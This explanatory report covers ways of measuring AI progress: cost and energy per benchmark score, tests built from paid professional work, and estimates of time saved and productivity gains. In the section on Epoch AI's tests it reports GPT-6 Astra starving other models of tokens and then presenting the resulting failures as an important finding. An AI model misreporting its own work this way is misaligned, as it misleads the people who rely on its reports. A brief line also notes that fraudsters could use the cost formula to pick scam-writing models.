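Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing a target score and tracking how much compute or money it takes to reach it, or by using plain accuracy, which has a true zero.

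### Compute for the same result

An AI model uses compute when it is trained and again each time it is run. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a model to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress because it comes from better methods rather than better chips.

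*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of running models at a given level of performance about 3-fold a year. The estimate is based on the prices of open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Among open-weight models that were the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and 4.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a little over 3 for algorithmic progress.

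The factor of 3 is what a careful buyer could get by choosing only the best deals, and a typical model may have improved much less. Across all the open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the 90% confidence interval includes no fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues think this is partly because developers of the other models had other aims, such as speed.

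Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a steeper trend in 2024, the "densing law". They found that the highest "capability density" among open models doubled about every three and a half months, or increased about elevenfold a year. A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number it actually has. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the compute needed to write one token is roughly proportional to how many of them the model uses.

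Density leaves out how many tokens a model writes, though. A model half the size that writes four times as many tokens before answering uses twice the compute. Density also leaves out training compute, which can be very large for a small model if its developer trains it for a long time or on a bigger model's output.

Researchers also disagree about whether these gains are available at every scale. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, researchers at MIT tested many of the known innovations in small models, added estimates from the literature for others, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They concluded that much of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which current language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a laboratory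 with a small budget gained far less from the switch than the largest companies did. If that's right, capability per FLOP has no single value, because it depends on how many FLOP the developer can afford.

### Accuracy per watt

For energy, the best-known ratio comes from a Stanford-led group. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Per Watt*, define it as follows:

intelligence per watt = mean accuracy across tasks / mean power draw while answering

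One study tested whether small models on people's own computers could take over some of the work of data centres. It ran more than 20 such models on eight kinds of chip, with about a million queries. Roughly half the queries came from real ChatGPT conversations, and most of the others came from a collection of reasoning questions. Chat messages rarely have one correct answer, so an AI judge compared the small model's chat replies with those of a leading model such as GPT-5, and the study counted a win or a tie as correct.

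By October 2025, at least one of the small models could handle 88.7% of the queries, assuming someone picks the right model for each query. The best single small model matched leading models on 71.3% of queries, up from 23.2% in 2023. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

Sending every query to the smallest model that could handle it would use 80% less energy than sending everything to a large model in the cloud. A router that chose the right model four times in five would still save 64%, with no loss of quality by the researchers' estimate. This finding is useful for planning a data centre, and it supports Nadella's worry about using scarce energy carelessly.

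Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested only single questions and answers. They left out agents and long documents, where small models trail by up to 45 percentage points. Agents do much of the work that companies now want to count. The tests also ran one query at a time, while a data centre normally serves many at once and spreads each chip's power use across them. The measured advantage of data-centre chips over a laptop, about 1.5 times for one model, is therefore probably too small.

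Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so from 71.3% it can rise by a factor of only 1.4. After that, intelligence per watt on these queries can improve only through lower power, however much better the models get.

Intelligence per watt also leaves out time, because a watt is a rate of energy use. Suppose two systems are both 80% accurate, but one draws 50 watts and takes a minute per answer, while the other draws 200 watts and takes five seconds. The slow system has four times the intelligence per watt, but it uses 3,000 joules per answer, compared with 1,000 for the fast one. The Stanford group also defines accuracy per joule, which is the better measure for an electricity bill. Watts matter more for a laptop or a phone, which can draw only so much power at any moment.

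An even bigger problem is that dividing a model's score by its power use can hide a high error rate. A small model that scores 60% at 20 watts gets 3 percentage points per watt, while a large one that scores 90% at 60 watts gets 1.5. The small model's ratio is twice as high, but it gets 400 of every thousand answers wrong, compared with 100 for the large one.

Retrying can make up for the small model's lower success rate only if its failures are random and someone can tell which answer is right. METR's results suggest that failures mostly aren't random. If each attempt takes the same time, three attempts at 20 watts use as much energy as one at 60 watts. Three independent attempts with a 60% chance each would produce at least one right answer 94% of the time.

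### The price of a fixed score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

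How fast prices fall depends on the subject and on how recently a model first reached a given level of performance. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competitors match it.

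Very little of the fall in AI prices comes from cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. It finds Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times more cost-effective than the company's P100 from 2016, but AI prices fall by about that factor in a year and a half. Some of the fall may not reflect better technology. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's post, points out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so prices can fall faster than costs.

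*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports much less dramatic results, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu, an Oxford researcher, built a price index like those statistical agencies use and estimated quality from benchmark scores. The table compares the different series, with Zhu's figures converted from logarithms.

| What the series follows | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | falls 13-fold |
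| The same, April 2024 to November 2025 (Gundlach and colleagues) | falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Posted prices, adjusted for model quality (Zhu) | fall by about half |
| Posted price of the same model (Zhu) | falls about 10% |
| Buyer's price per completed task (Zhu) | has stopped falling |
| Running whichever model holds the record (Gundlach and colleagues) | rises 3- to 18-fold |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. The 13-fold fall applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches an old score. Zhu's index covers the market more broadly, including models that were never the best deal. Zhu attributes the flat price per completed task to reasoning models, which increased token use faster than token prices fell. A company that insists on the best model available pays more every year, because each record score takes more computing than the last.

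Part of what looks like progress is higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues compared the trend in GPQA Diamond scores with and without a control for the cost of running the test. Among models with the highest scores for their price, improvement was about half as fast with cost held fixed. Controlling for cost made less difference for mathematics and programming, and none among the seven models that had set a record on GPQA Diamond, though seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and price well.

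Zhu's most worrying result is that the quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions during training, barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998). But it moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, against an estimated fall of 0.73. The price index is less robust because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. The same weakness should affect any ratio that uses a capability index as its numerator.

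### The cost of a successful task

Benchmark prices usually cover attempts, including failed ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), for example, divides the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks. A buyer needs the cost of a success. OpenAI's scorecard divides the full cost of the work by the number of tasks that met the required standard. When every attempt has the same cost and the same chance of success, this becomes:

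cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose one model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and another costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time. A person has to check every result, and each check costs $2.

- Cheap model: ($0.10 + $2) / 0.5 = $4.20 per success.
- Expensive model: ($1 + $2) / 0.95 = about $3.16 per success.

The model with ten times the price is the better buy when the cost of having a person check each attempt is included. Without that cost, it would be the worse buy, at $1.05 per success against $0.20 for the cheaper model. The two break even when a check costs 90 cents, so the better choice depends on how long a person takes to judge the work.

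By the same arithmetic, the price of AI can fall sharply while the price of finished work barely moves. If the cheap model became 13 times cheaper and no better, its cost per success would fall only from $4.20 to about $4.02, because almost all the money goes on checking, particularly checking failures. Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's post, also predicts that the cost of completed, checkable work will fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

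The formula understates the cost of unreliable models because it assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If a model can do half of the tasks and will never do the other half, someone else has to finish those. Suppose a person does so for $20 each after one failed attempt. The cheap model then costs $2.10 plus half of $20, or $12.10 per completed task. The expensive one costs $3 plus a twentieth of $20, or $4. The cheap model now costs about three times as much per completed task as the expensive one, rather than about a third more. Both calculations also assume that the checker catches every mistake, and a faulty contract that gets through may cost more than everything else in the calculation.

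### What a ratio can decide

A firm that has to process 10,000 insurance claims to a set standard can choose the system with the lowest cost per success. This works because the task, the standard and the number of claims are fixed, leaving only cost to compare. Accuracy per joule can settle a similar choice between two chips that run the same model.

When the amount or type of work can change, the ratio may improve even as less work gets done. A support team might resolve 1,000 complaints with AI at $3 each, then stop giving the AI anything difficult and resolve only the 100 easiest at $1 each. Its cost per resolved complaint would fall by two thirds, but 900 customers would lose the help they used to get. Because the ratio doesn't include the number of complaints resolved or who was left out, the manager would have to check both separately.

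The formula also doesn't account for the purpose of the work. A fraud gang can use it to choose a model for writing scam emails, and the less each successful email costs, the more people the gang can afford to cheat.

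## How much paid work can AI do to a client's standard?

Most of the scores so far come from exam questions, puzzles and programming tasks, but several groups have built tests from the kinds of jobs that clients and employers pay for. They give an AI system the instructions and files a professional would get, then judge whether the result is as good as a professional's. These tests still measure capability, since the work isn't for an actual client, but a buyer can learn more from a pass than from a correct answer to a chemistry question.

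Results vary widely between these tests. The best model scored 74% on one of them in February 2026. A newer model later got the top scores on two others, about 16% and 3%.

### Blind comparison in GDPval

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is meant to cover a broad range of office work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and includes the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. An occupation counted as mostly digital if a language model classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. People in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

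Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote as a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's deliverable with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because some models had a recognizable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

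The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

Two equally good human experts would each score 57% on this scale, not 100%, if graders called 14% of their comparisons ties, because each would win 43% and tie 14%. The AI's 74% is made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, so graders preferred its work more than twice as often as the human's (60% against 26%). The score doesn't measure how much of the AI's work was good enough to use, or how much worse the losing 26% was. Ties also affect comparisons between models. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 71%, three points lower than the Pro version, but it won 50% of its comparisons, ten points lower.

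Presentation accounts for some of the score. Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and layout faults, its win rate rose by five points. In a comparison published by Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham say they know little about how the graders made their choices, including what OpenAI did to get them to judge the work as a paying customer would, not by appearance.

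### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already finished, including product animations, architectural drawings and music arrangements. Most came from people on the freelance platform Upwork, who were paid for old work samples. Each project includes the brief, the input files, the freelancer's deliverable, and the time and price the freelancer reported. The projects took an average of 28.9 hours, with a mean price of $632.60 and a median of $200.

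Human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's. The AI's work passes only if it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it as the work they ordered. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, found that agents did well at making things from scratch and badly at complex edits and multi-step briefs. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The evaluators hadn't scored every project. If Fable 5 had failed all the unscored ones, its rate would be 14.6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete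 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5.2 is newer than any of these models, so the best rate today may well be higher.

Better models explain only part of the sixfold rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft. Comparing the July models with each other gives cleaner evidence of progress. Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8, though its spending limit was $150 per project instead of $50.

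If Fable 5 spent an average of $100 per project and 15.8% of its attempts passed, each accepted project would cost about $633, almost exactly the average price of the human version. If it spent the full $150 limit every time, each would cost about $950. Neither figure includes paying someone to check which attempts passed.

### Why similar tests disagree

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor with 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law.

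| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for AI | Past freelance projects |
| Main type of work | Research and writing | Banking, consulting, law | Visual and audio work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too | Only what the task needs |
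| Grader | Experts | AI with a checklist | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length doesn't explain these scores well. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but models did much worse on it than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall on projects that took people longer, so it decided not to calculate time horizons from the results. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

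The pass standards of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are also fairly similar, since both test whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The type of work is a more likely explanation. Mazeika and colleagues left out anything that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, which tilted the index towards images, video and 3D models. AI models are generally weaker at these than at text.

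Any selection of tasks suits some purposes better than others. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because the most advanced models will matter most in a few fields and are too expensive for much ordinary work. Their test, GDPx, covers fields including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is reasonable for an investor who wants to know where the best models will earn money. A labour minister should prefer OpenAI's selection, because the minister needs to know about real estate agents and government clerks too.

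The amount of context also affects results. GDPval's instructions include everything the agent needs to know, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it. In an office, finding the right version of a file and working out what the boss wants are often a large part of the job. APEX-Agents imitates some of this with duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients.

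A model's score also depends on the software around it. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial modelling tasks listed by Snorkel AI, OpenAI's Astra passes 15.8% of the tasks when it runs in Codex, the company's coding agent, and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

### One serious mistake

A grader can give partial credit for a job or fail it for a single serious mistake. Upwork tested agents on 322 real jobs that human freelancers had already completed to the client's satisfaction. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* reports that expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical. If an agent's work misses one critical criterion, the job doesn't count as complete.

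Suppose an agent meets each critical criterion 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would complete 77% of jobs with five such criteria, but only 36% of jobs with twenty. With partial credit, it would score 95% on both. Real mistakes probably cluster in the same jobs, which would make the drop smaller, but grading without partial credit still produces much lower scores. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks on which the top model, Fable 5, fully solved just 3%. The stronger models usually met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

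Strict grading can also make steady progress look sudden. If the agent in the example improved from 95% to 99% on each criterion, its completion rate on the twenty-criterion jobs would jump from 36% to 82%. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually and across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. Pass rates can still rise sharply when improvement is gradual, because many jobs can be just short of the standard at the same time.

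Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers would like to use AI models instead. The Center for AI Safety tried this for the Remote Labor Index, with an AI judge it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help people choose between models but not estimate how much work they can do.

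One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the judge was so generous. The brief was for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude, malformed 3D model that didn't match it. A judge can catch these flaws only by opening the 3D model in the right software and looking at it, and AI agents are still bad at operating such software.

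### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, so it didn't have to guess what a client would accept. Its staff regularly do tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and know what they would accept from a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, turned that standard into a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

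In October the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, so a manager who trusted the report would have been worse off than one without it.

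Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had people grade the work by hand and found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and stuck with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful with AI judges.

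GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. A company relying on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. But Epoch's work isn't typical of all work, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, also in November.

No model fully met the requirements of any task, but the test excluded some work that AI can do. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop tasks once AI can do them, only tasks that AI fails will remain, so a count of the work AI can do at Epoch should include the charts.

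### Counting jobs or counting dollars

An automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 animation. Suppose a model completes 90 of 100 small jobs worth $20 each and none of 10 large jobs worth $2,000 each. It has completed 82% of the jobs (90 of 110) but earned only 8% of the available money ($1,800 of $22,000).

Prices in the Remote Labor Index are skewed in the same direction, though less sharply. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so together those projects account for at most about $24,000 of the roughly $144,000 total. A model that completed only those projects would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most a sixth of the money. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also define "dollars earned", which adds up the human prices of the projects a model completes.

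Weighting by price makes a model's score depend heavily on a few verdicts. A single $10,000 project is worth 7% of the total, as much as 50 projects at the median price, so one evaluator's doubtful decision could noticeably change the score. The score also depends on how accurate the prices are. The Remote Labor Index uses what freelancers say they charged, while GDPval estimates a task's value by multiplying the expected hours by the median wage for the occupation.

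The human price also overstates what a buyer gains, because the buyer has to pay for the AI. Mazeika and colleagues propose another measure, "autoflation", which is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each. If the model in the example charges $5 for each small job it completes, the buyer saves $15 on each of 90 jobs, or $1,350 in all, which is 6% of $22,000. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it assumes that the buyer knows in advance which jobs the AI will complete.

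### What a finished deliverable leaves out

Every project in these tests starts after somebody has found the work and described it. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs, and for each one they had to persuade a client to hire them. The tests also leave out most of the dealings with the client. The Remote Labor Index excluded projects that required interaction with people, and GDPval's agents get one set of instructions and submit one result. Real clients change their minds, forget to mention things and ask for changes after seeing the first draft.

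Someone also has to take responsibility for mistakes. If an architect's floor plan has the wrong measurements, the client can demand a correction or refuse to pay, and may sue if a builder has already used the plan. An agent that makes the same mistake in a test only fails one project. A company that sends out an agent's work under its own name has to deal with the client if the work is wrong, so it will want a person to check it first. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even very high scores on these tests would shift people's time towards delegating and checking, without automating whole professions.

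The price of a freelance project covers more than producing the deliverable. If a freelancer charges $600 for a job that takes 24 hours of production and 6 hours of finding the client, discussing the brief and making corrections, about $120 of the price pays for work the tests don't cover. A "dollars earned" measure would still count the full $600 for an AI that produced only the deliverable.

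## How much time and output does AI use add to the economy?

A model adds to the economy only when someone uses it for work that matters, even if it has passed a test built from paid jobs. Economists usually measure what that use adds by how much time it saves. If a bookkeeper finishes the same accounts in six hours instead of eight, the other two hours can go into other work that increases what the economy produces. The time saved is hard to measure because nobody sees how long the work would have taken without AI.

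### Turning conversations into time saved

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Anthropic's own model, Claude, to analyze 100,000 anonymized conversations from the company's chat service, Claude.ai. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need to do the task without AI and how many minutes the user had spent on it with AI. Anthropic then matched the conversations to occupations using O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each job, and multiplied the hours without AI by the occupation's average wage.

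On average, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in labour without AI. Claude cut the time by an average of 80%. Time savings ranged from about 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

Anthropic checked Claude's guesses of how long 1,000 software tasks took against the recorded times. The rank correlation between guessed and actual times (1 would be a perfect ordering) was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code. Claude therefore guessed nearly as well as the developers, though neither guessed very well. Correlation also can't detect a consistent bias, and Claude tended to guess too high. If its guesses of how long tasks take without AI were all 50% too high, an estimated time saving of 80% would really be 70%.

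Claude also has no information about what happens after the chat ends. A lawyer may spend an hour correcting a draft that took ten minutes to produce, and only the ten minutes appear in the conversation. Randomized trials of AI tools have mostly found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and at least one found a loss.

### Adding up the savings

To get from tasks to a whole economy, Anthropic used Hulten's theorem, a rule named after the economist Charles Hulten. In its simplest form, each task contributes its share of costs times the saving on it:

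gain in productivity = sum over all tasks of (share of costs × saving)

Suppose a task accounts for 20% of a company's costs, and AI cuts the time it takes by 30% when it succeeds, which is on 60% of attempts. The company saves 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 3.6%, of its costs. This is much less than 30% because most of the company's costs are for other things, and the other 40% of attempts save nothing.

When AI saves a large share of the time a task takes, Anthropic replaces the percentage saved with a logarithm, ln(time without AI / time with AI). METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) reconstructs the calculation. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages. Saving 80% of the time makes those tasks five times faster, so the gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or nearly 18%. Anthropic assumes that AI takes ten years to reach every US workplace, so the gain is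 spread over ten years, at 1.8% a year. US labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, has grown 1.8% a year since 2019, so AI would double the growth rate.

Nearly half of Anthropic's 18% comes from assuming that people do more of the tasks AI speeds up. According to *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the logarithm assumes that people do 1% more of a task whenever the time it takes falls by 1%. If people instead kept doing exactly the same tasks as before, an 80% saving on 11% of their time would free 8.8% of it, enough to raise output by about 10%.

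The calculation also assumes that a task's share of wages reflects how much it contributes, that people use the saved time productively, and that the conversations are typical of each task. METR doubts that the conversations are typical. People choose what to bring to Claude, and a translator who gets a fivefold speed-up on some paragraphs may do the difficult ones by hand. But two other assumptions make the estimate too low. Anthropic counted no gain on tasks missing from its sample, and it assumed that AI would stay at its late-2025 level for the next ten years, although AI has already improved since then.

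*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) redid the calculation with a larger sample and allowed for failed tasks. Claude judged whether it had succeeded in each conversation, and the researchers multiplied each task's time saving by its success rate. They also tried dropping the assumption that workers can easily make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones. For example, a teacher who plans lessons in half the time still has to spend the same hours in the classroom.

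| What the calculation allows for | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Slow tasks that hold up the rest | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Workers shifting easily to tasks that AI speeds up, no failures | 2.2 to 2.6 |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest, although they all come from the same conversations. So the growth estimate depends at least as much on how the parts of a job depend on each other as on how much time AI saves on each part.

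Even the figures that allow for failure assume that a failed attempt wastes no time. In the earlier example, if each failure added 10% to the time the task takes, the gain would drop from 3.6% to 2.8%.

### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

A randomized trial can measure how AI changes the time work takes without anyone having to guess how long it would have taken otherwise. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers (16 of them, according to Fortune). The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to the blogger Dubach (2026).

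That mistake is a reason to distrust surveys. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial was under way, and by 2 in March 2026. The respondents weren't the people in the trial, so their estimates may have been accurate. But METR's own staff, who were likely to remember the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

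METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though this may also be because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which are the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't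 say how long a task had taken.

The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than METR measured, but nobody knows how much larger. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because a trial needs people who are willing to work without AI.

### Twice as many code changes

Another approach is to count what developers produce before and after they start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. The company counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

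AI may not have caused all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to the developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase appeared across all developers at once in early 2026. It could also have come from AI, for example from automated reviewers, but the researchers can't tell from the data. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so even the 1.5-fold estimate is uncertain.

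He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though the company had made the number of pull requests a target and developers could have raised it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request by then. That is cheap compared with a developer's salary if the extra code is useful, but He and colleagues couldn't measure what it achieved.

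### From lines of code to software people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains closer to the point where software reaches customers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who use every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

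| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Productivity would appear to rise 180% if measured by commits, but 30% if measured by releases. Both figures can be correct because they measure different stages of the same work. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, so the 30% may understate the increase in what users receive.

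The evidence from users is even less encouraging. Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen overall, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

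The table gives particular reason for caution about using lines of code to measure output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that this implies Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive, if a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. On GitHub, lines of code rose about six times as much as commits did, so AI-assisted code may well be less concise. If so, Anthropic's eightfold increase would imply a smaller productivity gain.

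### Where the gains go

Code review accounts for much of the lost gain. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but developers can reverse only the mistakes that somebody notices. Bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests as a whole, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

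To measure how much people's work limits the AI's, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for too little of another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, where extras of one are useless without the other. At one, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of review, and Anthropic's original calculation assumes this value for the tasks within a job.

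Suppose coding and review each account for half the cost of finished software, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × review^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 times its starting level and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 24%. With an elasticity of one, it would rise by 67%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, so further improvements in coding tools would be worth almost nothing to the company. If reviewers also got through 20% more work, output would be 47% higher than at the start, so this modest improvement in review would add about as much as nearly tripling the code.

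Estimates of the time AI saves can overstate the gain, because AI leads people to do things they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a gain of 33%, while the new day's work would have taken twelve hours without it, a gain of 50%. The true gain in value is between the two, provided the engineer divides the day sensibly.

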